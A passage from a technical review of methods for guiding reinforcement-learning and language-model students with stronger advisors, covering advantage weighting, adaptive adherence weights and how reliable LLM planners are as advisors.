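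A stronger language model can advise a student model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning, it writes whole solutions for the student to copy. In on-policy distillation, which works like kickstarting, the student writes the solutions and the stronger model supplies its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's text.

Many of these students learn from the checker through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. The student attempts a question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so before any division every token in a right attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and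 the student still learns nothing from them.

### Mixing the advisor's solutions with the student's

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. It groups one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, with seven of the student's own attempts. They kept only DeepSeek-R1 solutions with the right answer, so the advisor's solution always earns a reward of 1. Its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. If all seven student attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the advantage is 0.875. If six succeed, the advantage is 0.125, and if all seven do, it is zero. The pull toward the advisor therefore weakens separately for each question as the student gets better at it, without a schedule.

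At first, the pull varied widely between tokens in the same solution. The objective moved the student's raw output for an advised token in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the student's probability for that token. This is 0.25 for a token at 50% but only 0.01 for a token at 1%, so the student mostly reinforced what it already tended to write. Yan and colleagues replaced π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which makes the pull 0.07 for the token at 50% and 0.08 for the token at 1%.

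LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier RL methods on six mathematics benchmarks, and several groups built on it. ReLIFT alternates between SFT and RL, while SRFT combines the two losses in every batch. Prefix-RFT and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) give the student the opening of an existing solution and train it with RL on the continuation.

A simpler alternative is to finish SFT before starting RL. LUFFY and its successors appeared to beat this sequence, but *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the apparent gain to two software bugs. One bug, in the DeepSpeed training library, dropped the gradients from all but the first part of each batch. The other gave small batches equal weight regardless of how many tokens they contained. Both weakened the SFT baselines, and fixing them raised the average score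 after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0.

With working software, SFT followed by RL scored 57.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks. The mixed methods scored between 46.3, for a new run of LUFFY, and 53.2, for SRFT. The SRFT paper's own SFT baseline had been weakened by poorly chosen training settings. The gap was much larger, 43.7 to 21.5, for Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with less mathematics in its training data. After SFT, Llama answered about 60% of the training questions correctly when RL began, while the mixed methods started near zero. On science and general-knowledge questions, however, SRFT stayed ahead, 62.5 to 59.9.

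These students improved when reward replaced imitation, unlike the network-defence student, which got worse. GRPO has no critic, which removes one suspected cause of that decline, and these students still had much room to improve after SFT. The later papers discussed below do not include SFT followed by RL in their main comparisons, so their gains over other baselines may overstate the value of the new methods.

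### Matching a distant advisor

On-policy distillation often uses reverse KL, which scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the advisor's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the best possible score is 0.69, when the advisor gives it a probability of 1. If the advisor gives it a probability of one in a million, the score is −13.1, a penalty about 19 times the size of the best score. The penalty also doesn't indicate which of the other 150,000 tokens would have been better.

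In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. Training was stable with a larger model from the same family. With a stronger model from another family, whose solutions look quite different from the student's own, reward fell, gradients spiked and the student's answers kept getting longer, all within about 100 steps. Training failed in the same way with a closer approximation of the KL divergence, which used 100 tokens at each position.

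TGPO instead uses the cloning loss to train the student to predict the advisor's most likely next token at each position in the student's own text. The student then learns what to write instead, and a single unlikely token can no longer dominate the update. TGPO adds this loss to GRPO with a small weight that falls steadily to zero by step 200. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a student with seven billion parameters and the advisor from the other family.

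| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reverse KL alone | 25.7 |
| SFT on the advisor's solutions | 39.5 |
| Reverse KL and reward (KDRL) | 41.7 |
| Reward alone | 43.4 |
| TGPO with a constant weight | 44.1 |
| LUFFY | 44.4 |
| TGPO with a fading weight | 45.6 |

Adding reverse KL to the reward lowered performance overall, while TGPO scored 2.2 points higher than reward alone. But Limozin and colleagues reached 57.0 with SFT followed by RL, 11 points higher than TGPO, using the same student model and benchmarks. Their solutions came from a different advisor, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the size of the gap makes it doubtful that TGPO is the better use of an advisor.

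Even an advisor closely matched to the student can give poor advice when it has to continue from a bad start. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) showed this with agents on tool-use, office-software, simulated-household and online-shopping tasks. The advisor was a frozen copy of the student, given written guidance on how to solve the tasks. The researchers separately varied which model took the earlier actions and which wrote the current one, and trained the student to match the advisor's next-token probabilities.

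The student did best in 10 of 12 settings when it had taken the earlier actions and the advisor wrote the current one. It did worst in all 12 when it had written the current action too, as in standard on-policy distillation. With an eight-billion-parameter student in the online shop, the success rate was 73.3% in the first case and 58.9% in the second. When the advisor had to finish an action the student had half written, the share of appropriate actions dropped from 80.2% to 56.2%. Fully student-written text was still useful as a small part of a mixture, especially late in training.

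### Weighting advice by its effect on the student

An advisor may also choose a route that it can finish but the student usually cannot. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, analyse a task with a safe route and a difficult one. In one version, the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time. It succeeds on 10% of those attempts and on 90% of its attempts by the safe route. The advisor takes the difficult route 90% of the time and succeeds on 90% of attempts by either route. Overall, the student succeeds 82% of the time and the advisor 90%.

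If the student copied only the advisor's choice of route, it would succeed 18% of the time. If it moved toward the advisor by the same fraction at every step, its success rate would fall to about 70% before recovering, and it would have to move seven-eighths of the way to the advisor to get back to 82%. Adding a reward term does not necessarily prevent the fall. In this example, a small update on the combined objective lowers the success rate whenever the adherence weight λ is above about 0.26. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any positive weight, there is a task where such an update lowers the success rate. Their proof covers only one small update, so it does not rule out a later recovery, but a student much smaller than its advisor may never get close enough to the advisor's behavior to recover.

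Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), weights each advised token by its effect on the student's own chances. Let h be the text so far, π the student and p the advisor. Ordinary distillation with forward KL maximises the average of

Σₐ p(a | h) · log π(a | h)

over the student's texts. AOPD instead maximises the average of

Σₐ p(a | h) · A(h, a) · log π(a | h)

Here A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h) is the usual advantage, with the student writing everything after token a. In the example, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72 for the difficult route and 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08 for the safe one. The student therefore moves away from the difficult route, even though the advisor usually takes it. These advantage weights can reverse the pull toward bad advice. SAGE's could only reduce it, and they made no consistent difference.

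A small AOPD update changes each token's probability roughly in proportion to p · A. Each change affects the expected reward in proportion to A, so the total effect is proportional to the sum of p · A², which is never negative. Under ordinary distillation, the corresponding sum is of p · A, which is negative when the advisor's usual choices don't suit the student. The guarantee for AOPD assumes small, exact updates with the true advantages. It also doesn't cover the long run, and a student that avoids a difficult route gets little practice at it.

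### Estimating the effect from ordinary attempts

Measuring Q directly would mean inserting each advised token and having the student finish the solution many times. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this by reusing the student's ordinary attempts. Let R be an attempt's reward, b the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, and aₜ the token that the student chose at step t. The estimate for that step is

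(R − b) · [w · log π(aₜ | h) − Σₐ p(a | h) · log π(a | h)]

where w is the advisor's probability for aₜ divided by the probability the student gave it when writing the attempt.

To see why this works, we can average the first part over the student's possible choices. The student picks token a with the probability in the denominator of w, so that probability cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of p(a) · (Q(a) − b) · log π(a). In the second part, the average reward from this point on is V, which gives the sum of p(a) · (V − b) · log π(a). Subtracting one sum from the other removes b and leaves the AOPD objective.

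After a success, the update makes the student's own tokens more probable, especially those the advisor also gives a high probability. After a failure, it makes them less probable and the advisor's alternatives more probable. If the advisor's probabilities equal the student's, the update reduces to ordinary learning from reward, so the advisor's skill does not limit the student's.

The estimate is right on average but noisy, because thousands of tokens share a single reward given at the end. The researchers therefore cap w at 4 and limit the advisor's probability for any token to four times the student's. If the student writes a token once in 1,000 times, the advisor is treated as writing it at most four times in 1,000, which weakens advice that is new to the student. If all the attempts at a question fail, R − b is zero and AOPD ignores the advisor, whereas LUFFY's pull is strongest in that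 case.

### Results of advantage weighting

In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B. Its advisors came from the same model family, with four billion parameters for mathematics and eight billion for programming. The first four columns show percentage scores on mathematics tests, and the last two show percentage scores on programming tests.

| Training | Open-Thoughts | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT | HumanEval | MultiPL-E |
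|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 68.0 | 23.3 | 53.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 31.0 |
| Reward alone (GRPO) | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 | 71.8 | 31.1 |
| Reverse KL and reward (KDRL) | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 33.2 |
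| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

Ordinary distillation accounts for most of the improvement on the competition problems, and AOPD adds a few points on four of the six tests. AIME has only 30 questions, so AOPD's 2.4-point lead there equals less than one question. The two directions of KL gave similar results in mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' account, since this student and its advisors are closely related.

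AOPD gained more when the advisor was the student itself and had been shown the correct solution. On AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 35.0% with AOPD, 15.6% with ordinary distillation and 22.3% with reward alone. An eight-billion-parameter student scored 52.1%, 41.7% and 30.6% respectively. But on one biology test, a four-billion-parameter student fell from 36% to 32% with AOPD and rose to 44% with ordinary distillation. That test has 50 questions, so the difference between the two methods is six answers.

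The researchers also tested whether advice helps. In 512 solutions by the student, they replaced one token with the advisor's most likely choice and had the student finish from there. At random positions, the change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 6.9% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 8.0%. Where the two models disagreed most, the figures were 9.6% and 9.8%. Some of the answers probably changed for reasons unrelated to the advice, because a student that rewrites the rest of a solution may reach a different answer anyway. A control that kept the student's own token would have shown how often this happens.

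### Whether misleading guidance drops out

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the checker to filter the advice. In their method, MENTOR, the advisor helps to write half of the student's eight attempts at each question. Each token in a guided attempt comes from a mixture of the two models' probabilities. The advisor's share grows with the student's entropy and reaches 100% at roughly the most uncertain 5% of tokens. Both kinds of attempt then train the student, but the advantage of a guided attempt is

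α · max(0, R − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward of the unguided attempts. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 over 120 steps.

Jiang and colleagues argue that misleading guidance is filtered out automatically. With rewards of 0 and 1, a guided attempt that ends in a wrong answer has an advantage of zero, so the student learns nothing from it. If guidance never led to a right answer, only the unguided attempts would affect training, as in ordinary GRPO.

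The argument holds for guided attempts that fail, but attempts guided by bad advice sometimes succeed. Suppose unguided attempts succeed 25% of the time and following a piece of advice lowers this to 10%. If failures counted too, the advice would have an average advantage of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25, or −0.15. MENTOR sets the advantages of failures to zero, which leaves 0.1 × 0.75, or +0.075, so the guided attempts make the student more likely to follow the harmful advice. Once the student starts to follow the advice in unguided attempts, those attempts push the other way, so the damage may be temporary.

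A checker that wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers would have the same effect. Between a tenth and a fifth of the reward in these experiments was for using the required format, so the reward was not purely 0 or 1. Early in training, a wrong guided answer in the right format could therefore score higher than the student's own badly formatted answers and earn a positive advantage.

A right answer can also follow from bad reasoning. The paper prints a solution by a model trained with QuestA, a method that gives the student the first half of the advisor's solution as a hint. The problem concerns a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. The model places the right angle at B but also calls BC the hypotenuse, which is impossible because the hypotenuse lies opposite the right angle. It still multiplies the correct two sides and gets the right answer, 144. A reward based only on the final answer would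 reinforce the false step as much as the others. AOPD has the same weakness, because its advantages come from the same kind of reward.

MENTOR nevertheless outperformed the methods it was compared with. With a seven-billion-parameter student, it averaged 46.7 over nine benchmarks, against 44.1 for QuestA and 42.8 for both LUFFY and training on reward alone. Even with the filter, MENTOR needed to fade the advice. On AIME 2024, the student scored 18.3 when α fell to zero but 13.9 when α stayed at 1, slightly below the 14.2 of a student trained without guidance.

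### Paying less for answers that needed help

An advisor can also give hints during training without any imitation loss. In *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the student first answers a science question alone. If the answer is wrong, an advisor reads it and writes a short hint, and the student tries again. Training applies only to the student's words. But the student may get better at using hints without getting better at answering alone.

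SocraticPO therefore gives a smaller reward for a right answer the more rounds of help the student needed. A right first answer gets a reward of 1, and a right answer in a later round gets the average reward of all attempts in the batch up to that point. Suppose the student answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at first, and 20 of the other 40 after one hint. The assisted right answers get 0.6 each, and the average over all 140 attempts is then 0.51. The reward for an independent right answer is 0.49 above that average, and the reward for an assisted one is only 0.09 above it. If both got 1, both would be 0.43 above the average.

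The student model had four billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy when answering alone after training, averaged over chemistry, physics, biology and materials science.

| Reward for assisted answers | Hints from a copy of the original student | Hints from a 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward so far | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Multiplied by 0.8 each round | 74.1% | 72.6% |
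| Full reward | 71.9% | 70.6% |

RL without help reached 73.9%, so giving hints and full reward for assisted answers was worse than giving no hints. The better advisor also hurt performance more when assisted answers earned full reward, although it was more useful under the full method.

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as the student waiting for help and still collecting the full reward. But each answer is rewarded separately, and a wrong first answer earns nothing even if the next one is right, so the student has no direct incentive to fail at first. It seems more likely that much of the training teaches the student to answer after seeing a hint, a skill that the final test does not use. In another comparison, accuracy fell to 70.6% when the researchers replaced the hints with a fixed request to try again, so training on second attempts can apparently lower accuracy even when the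 student gets no real help.

Under this rule, if the student gets every first answer in a batch wrong, the average reward is zero and assisted answers earn nothing, so the hints don't help when the student most needs them. This student was unlikely to face that problem because it answered 55% of the questions correctly before training.

Giving the advisor the correct answers made the student worse in most cases. The researchers suspect that the hints gave away parts of the solution even though the prompt forbade it, and that an advisor given the answer tends to work backwards from it instead of finding the student's mistake.

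## Setting the weight from evidence about the advisor

SocraticPO identified harmful hints by training several students to the end and comparing their scores. Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning (TGRL) makes a similar comparison during training. It trains one student on advice and reward and another on reward alone, then strengthens or weakens the pull toward the advisor depending on which student gets more reward.

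In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) used path-finding programs and other RL agents as advisors. The method needs only an advisor that can give action probabilities in any state the student reaches, so a language model could serve as the advisor.

### Comparing the guided student with one that learns from reward

Let J_R be a policy's expected return and J_I the negative of its adherence loss, added up over an attempt. The guided student's policy π has to maximise

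J_R(π) + λ_max · J_I(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_R)

where π_R is the policy of the reward-only student. The guided student should follow the advice as far as it can without earning less than the reward-only student.

To enforce the constraint, the researchers use a Lagrange multiplier m, which works like a price on breaking it. (The paper calls the multiplier λ, a symbol that stands for the adherence weight here.) They add m · (J_R(π) − J_R(π_R)) to the objective, which then becomes

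(1 + m) · J_R(π) + λ_max · J_I(π) − m · J_R(π_R)

The guided student cannot influence the last term. Dividing the rest by 1 + m gives the usual combined objective, with an adherence weight of

λ = λ_max / (1 + m)

After each round of practice, m changes by a small step μ times the gap between the students, and it never drops below zero:

m ← m − μ · (J_R(π) − J_R(π_R))

The pull gets stronger as m falls, which happens when the guided student is ahead, and weaker as m rises, which happens when the reward-only student is ahead. The printed algorithm has a plus sign here, but the derivation gives a minus. Shenfeld and colleagues set λ_max to 3 and started m at 9, so λ began at 0.3. It would fall to 0.1 if m rose to 29.

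Each student gathers half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. This requires an RL algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, which PPO does badly. The shared attempts also provide an estimate of the gap between the students. The less the recorded actions improve on a student's usual behaviour, the better that student must be. This estimate reduces the practice needed, but it relies on the critic, which was a suspected cause of the network-defence student's decline.

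### A floor at the reward-only student's level

The constraint only requires the guided student to perform at least as well as a student trained on reward alone, so the guided student can still end up worse than the advisor. In the network-defence experiments, PPO without advice settled below an advisor that scored about 70. A student that copied this advisor and then fell to PPO's level would still satisfy the constraint.

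The update rule might have limited that fall anyway. As long as the guided student was ahead of PPO, λ would have risen and pulled it back toward the advisor. None of the seven attempted repairs did this.

But the same rule can also pull too hard. In the RELAY experiments, the student on the medical task did better with a permanent teacher than with none, but did best with a teacher for only the first part of training. TGRL would have increased the pull here, because it compares only the first two cases and so can't show when less advice would work better.

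Raising the floor to the advisor's level would not always work, because the advisor may have information the student cannot get. A more attainable floor would be the best policy the student has reached, such as the network-defence student's policy at the end of imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this.

The floor also doesn't protect against bad advice when the reward-only student learns nothing. The guided student is then ahead as soon as it earns any reward, and λ climbs toward its maximum no matter how flawed the advice is. Sharing attempts between the two students reduces this risk, because the reward-only student can learn from successes that the advice made possible.

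### Results with strong and weak advisors

In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target angle using only touch and the positions of its own joints. The advisor could also observe the pen's position and speed. The advisor succeeded in 78% of attempts, TGRL in 73%, imitation alone in 54%, and RL alone in 47%.

TGRL also did better than students with fixed weights on this task. Its λ started high and gradually fell. Under the update rule, λ can fall only when the reward-only student appears to be ahead, so the shared attempts had probably made that student much better than RL alone, which reached 47%.

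Shenfeld and colleagues tested weaker advisors in two mazes. In Tiger Door, a corridor forks, with a goal at the end of one branch and a trap at the end of the other. The goal and trap swap places at random. The advisor knows which is which, but the student doesn't, though it can find out by first walking to a button. In Lava Crossing, stepping on lava ends the attempt, and the student sees only a small patch of the maze in front of it.

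| Advisor's success rate | Student in Tiger Door | Student in Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

RL alone never succeeded in Lava Crossing, so even the 40% advisor was useful. Its student surpassed it but still failed in about a third of attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that when the best policy is far from the advisor's, the policies in between may perform worse, and the student can get stuck imitating the advisor.

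### An advisor that knows what the student cannot see

The advisor in Tiger Door never walks to the button because it already knows where the goal is. A student that copies it also skips the button but doesn't know where the goal is, so it picks a branch at random at the fork and finds the goal half the time. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for this difference between the advisor's policy and the one a student learns by copying it.

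The main example has four doors. Door 1 needs a code and earns a reward of 1. The other three open without a code, but one of them earns 2 and the others lose 2 each, and the good door changes every time. The advisor knows the good door and always opens it. A student that copies the advisor sees no pattern in its choices, so it learns to open each of the three doors a third of the time, for an average reward of −0.67. The best policy for the student is to learn the code and open door 1, which the advisor never does. Imitating first and learning from reward later makes this harder, because the student has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

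Weihs and colleagues prove that a copying student learns the average of the advisor's choices over all the situations that look the same to it. Their method, ADVISOR, uses this to set a separate weight for each state. It adds an extra output to the student's network, the imitator, that learns only by copying the advisor. If the imitator cannot predict the advisor's action, the student probably lacks the information behind it. With d(s) as the KL divergence between the advisor and the imitator in state s, and c as a constant, the loss in that state is

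w · L_adherence + (1 − w) · L_RL, where w = exp(−c · d(s))

The adherence weight λ is therefore w/(1 − w). Suppose c is 4. At the doors, a perfect imitator gives the advised door a probability of one third, so d is ln 3, w is 0.012 and λ is about 0.01. In a state where the imitator gives the advised action a probability of 0.99, w is 0.96 and λ is about 24. The student copies the advisor almost completely in states where it can imitate the advice accurately, and learns from reward elsewhere.

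The table shows the average reward to expect from the best of ten random choices of training settings. In the last column, the advisor recommends random actions once the student gets close to the goal.

| Training | Four doors | Lava maze | Lava maze, partly random advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Other combinations of imitation and reward | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
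| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The results in realistic 3D homes were less one-sided. ADVISOR reached given coordinates in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for RL alone. When the task was to find a named kind of object, ADVISOR led 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training, but RL alone finished slightly ahead, 31.6% to 29.9%.

ADVISOR's weight on imitation measures whether the student can copy the advice, not whether the advice is good. ADVISOR coped with the partly random advisor because the imitator could not predict the random actions, so the weight fell where the advice was useless. The weight would not fall for consistent mistakes. If a language model always recommends the red key, even when it is the wrong one, the imitator soon predicts this perfectly, and ADVISOR trains the student to copy it.

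ADVISOR also fails in Tiger Door, where Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did no better than plain imitation. The student can copy the advisor perfectly up to the fork, so ADVISOR keeps the imitation weight high there, but the detour to the button has to begin before the fork. TGRL uses one weight for all states, so when it falls, reward can change what the student does before the fork. But TGRL cannot drop bad advice in one place and keep good advice in another. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a weight that varies by state as future work.

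Language models can have the same kind of advantage over their students. The teacher in RELAY could read the marking criteria, and SAGE's advisor knew which object to fetch, which its student may not have known.

### Weights that fade with the student's progress

Training a second student is expensive, and newer systems with language models look for signals that the student already produces. Zhang, Sun and Chirikjian (2025), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the student's entropy, which SAGE compares with a threshold. In their system, G2RL-LM, GPT-4 divides a task into subgoals and GPT-4 Turbo proposes moves toward the current one. Repeated replies provide the advisor's probabilities p, and the adherence loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p). Its weight in a state s is

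λ = λ₀ · H(s)

where λ₀ is a constant and H(s) is the entropy of the student's action probabilities. With six equally likely actions, H is 1.79. Once the student gives one action a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, H is 0.07, so the pull is 25 times weaker.

This removes the need for a schedule, but copying a mistake lowers the entropy, as in SAGE. The pull therefore weakens at about the time the student has learned the advisor's mistakes and rarely tries anything else.

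In the longest task, which lasted more than 1,000 steps, a simulated robot arm took a vial from a drawer, put it in a rack and sent it off on a conveyor belt. The agents that learned by RL first imitated demonstrations.

| Method | Success rate on the long task |
|---|---|
| PPO without advice | 1.5% |
| Language model alone, without subgoals | 63.5% |
| Language model alone, with subgoals | 69.7% |
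| Student, advice without subgoals | 76.4% |
| Student, advice with subgoals | 95.2% |

Zhang and colleagues set λ₀ to 1 because 10 made early learning faster but less steady, and 0.1 made it steadier but slower. They did not compare the entropy weight with a constant weight or a schedule like LLM4Teach's. The student clearly gained from the advice, but it is unknown how much the adaptive weight contributed.

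A method from February 2026 changes the advantage instead of adding a loss. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, store a language model's subgoals and partial routes in a memory, along with the student's own successes. Each of the student's steps receives a score U, which is high if the step resembles a stored route that had a similar goal and a high estimated reward. PPO then trains on

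A + ξ · U

where A is the usual advantage and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The system asks the language model for more advice only when the student has found nothing useful in the memory for several attempts in a row. On new layouts of a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, the student succeeded in 95.3% of attempts. An LLM4Teach student, which needs far more queries, reached 97.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

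Nourzad and Joe-Wong state that U becomes negligible once the student outgrows the advice. They reason that advantages are close to zero early in training, when the student rarely finds a reward, and later become informative enough to outweigh U. But advantages can also shrink late in training, because a student that nearly always chooses well cannot do much better than its own average. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also give no rule for lowering ξ.

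Suppose the student has found a new route with an advantage of 0.05, and the advised route has an advantage of −0.05. If U is 0.2 for the advised route and 0 for the new one, and ξ is 1, the advised route totals 0.15 and the new one 0.05, so PPO favours the worse route. Potential-based shaping would avoid this. The memory may correct itself, since the new route can enter it after a success, but the experiments did not include misleading advice.

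### Six ways to change reliance on a language model

Changing a weight is only one way to limit the damage from bad advice. The review *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, November 2026) lists six decisions that a system can adjust as it learns how reliable its language model is. The table pairs each with an example from the training systems in earlier sections.

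| Kind of reliance | What the system decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the language model or another source supplies the advice | A planning program gives the hints instead of Llama |
| Influence | How much weight the advice gets | LLM4Teach lowers the adherence weight |
| Invocation | When to ask for new advice | SAGE asks when the student is uncertain |
| Oversight | Whether to check advice before using it | LUFFY keeps only solutions with the right answer |
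| Persistence | Whether to go on using earlier advice | Volovikova and colleagues filter out plans that work poorly |
| Latitude | Which options the language model may choose from | LLM4Teach offers it five |

A system can rely less on its language model only if it has something else to rely on. Oversight, for instance, requires a way to check the advice, and reducing the advice's influence requires other information to weigh against it. For a student, that information is mostly the reward, so a weight near zero does little to help a student that has never earned a reward.

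The review also describes evidence from outside RL that such adjustments help. CALIPER, a program that searches for good designs by running experiments, relies on a language model's predictions only after testing them against its own measurements. It did as well as a version that always used the predictions when they were right, and better when they were wrong.

### Estimating how reliable the advisor is

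Samani and Atkeson illustrate the problem with an experiment on GPT-4 from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in Blocksworld, where a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern. On the first try, 40 of its plans were valid. When an external program checked each plan and GPT-4 could revise the invalid ones, the number rose to 88. The higher figure measures GPT-4 and the checker together, so a designer deciding how far to trust GPT-4's unchecked advice should use the first-try figure of 40 out of 100.

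GPT-4 was much worse as a judge of plans. When it replaced the checking program, the process ended with 55 valid plans and 45 invalid ones. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one of the valid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59% were valid, hardly more than the 55% among all 100, so its approval was almost no evidence that a plan was valid.

A judge's errors can also change with the wording of the problem. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a language model accepted only 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. (These counts imply an accuracy of 82%, but the paper gives 72%.) In a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names, it accepted 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones.

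Samani and Atkeson give four warnings about such estimates, and all of them apply to training a student:

- A system learns only about advice that it uses or checks. Once a schedule sets λ to zero, it would not notice that a new version of the advisor had improved, so they recommend checking a random sample throughout.
- An estimate holds only for the kind of situation it came from. SAGE's student asks when it is uncertain, and the advisor may be better or worse in those states than elsewhere.
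- Language models often share mistakes, so agreement between an advisor and a judge can make both look too reliable.
- An average hides rare, serious errors. An advisor that is right 99% of the time may still send the student into lava.

Even a perfect estimate of the advisor's success rate would not be enough to set the weight. In one of SAGE's card tasks, the advisor with the far lower score produced the better student. TGRL avoids this problem by measuring how the advice affects the student's reward, but it requires training a second student.

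### How reliable language models are at planning now

The GPT-4 figures are now far out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which includes results for 2026 models, tested language models without tools on 360 new planning tasks from eight domains. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had more than 400 blocks. The study also replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

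| Planner | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini solved 68% of the tasks overall, but its success rate varied widely by domain. It solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners that break after one use, and only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A single adherence weight based on the average would be too low for the spanner tasks and too high for Sokoban.

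Reliability also varies between recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for GPT-5.4, each working alone, in the version of Blocksworld with meaningless names. A smaller language model scored the plans, and when it scored the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 percentage points.

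Many student policies learn from smaller open models because training needs so many queries. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 solved 67.5% of 40 small Blocksworld problems, and 40% after they renamed everything. They also used 140 earlier results to decide when to trust Qwen and when to call a conventional planner. This raised the share of problems solved to at least 99%, from between 50% and 73%. But the conventional planner solved every problem, so never trusting Qwen would have scored 100%.

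An advisor may also be better at one kind of advice than another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are possible and what each one does, but didn't help much with questions about which states are reachable and which intermediate results every plan must achieve. Good subgoals depend on the answers to those harder questions, so a model that gives sound advice about the next move may still deserve a lower weight for its subgoals.

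The strongest models now make milder mistakes, at least in sliding puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% for both execution and coordination, but their plans averaged 8 to 13 moves longer than the shortest ones. A student that copied such plans would solve the puzzles, but learning from reward would shorten its solutions only slowly, as with the inefficient advice in LLM4Teach.

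## Performance in scenarios not met in training

A student's score, like an estimate of its advisor's reliability, holds only for the kind of situation it came from. A student that has learned to open the blue door in its training rooms may fail in a new room, depending on what is new about it:

- In a new layout, the keys and the door are in different places, but the task is the same.
- With a new goal or instruction, the student has to do something it never practised, such as bringing the key back after opening the door.
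- Under changed rules, familiar actions have different effects or names. The red key might now open the blue door.
- With a changed appearance, everything works as before but looks different, perhaps because the simulator draws keys in another style.

A student that has learned to always take the blue key does well in new layouts but fails when the rule changes. A student that follows the new rule may still not recognise a key drawn in another style. Success in one kind of new scenario is therefore weak evidence that a student will succeed in others.

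In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used RL to train policies for a simulated household robot on 150,000 written instructions. Most of the policies succeeded almost every time in new houses when the instructions were familiar. But on 1,000 unseen instructions, the best policy had an average success rate of 42%, and the next best 25%.

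Many of the systems in earlier sections faced situations only slightly different from those in training. SAGE was tested on new layouts of its training tasks, each of the nine simulated networks had its own student, and the test on unseen goals in Contra took place before joint training.

### Cards and street directions

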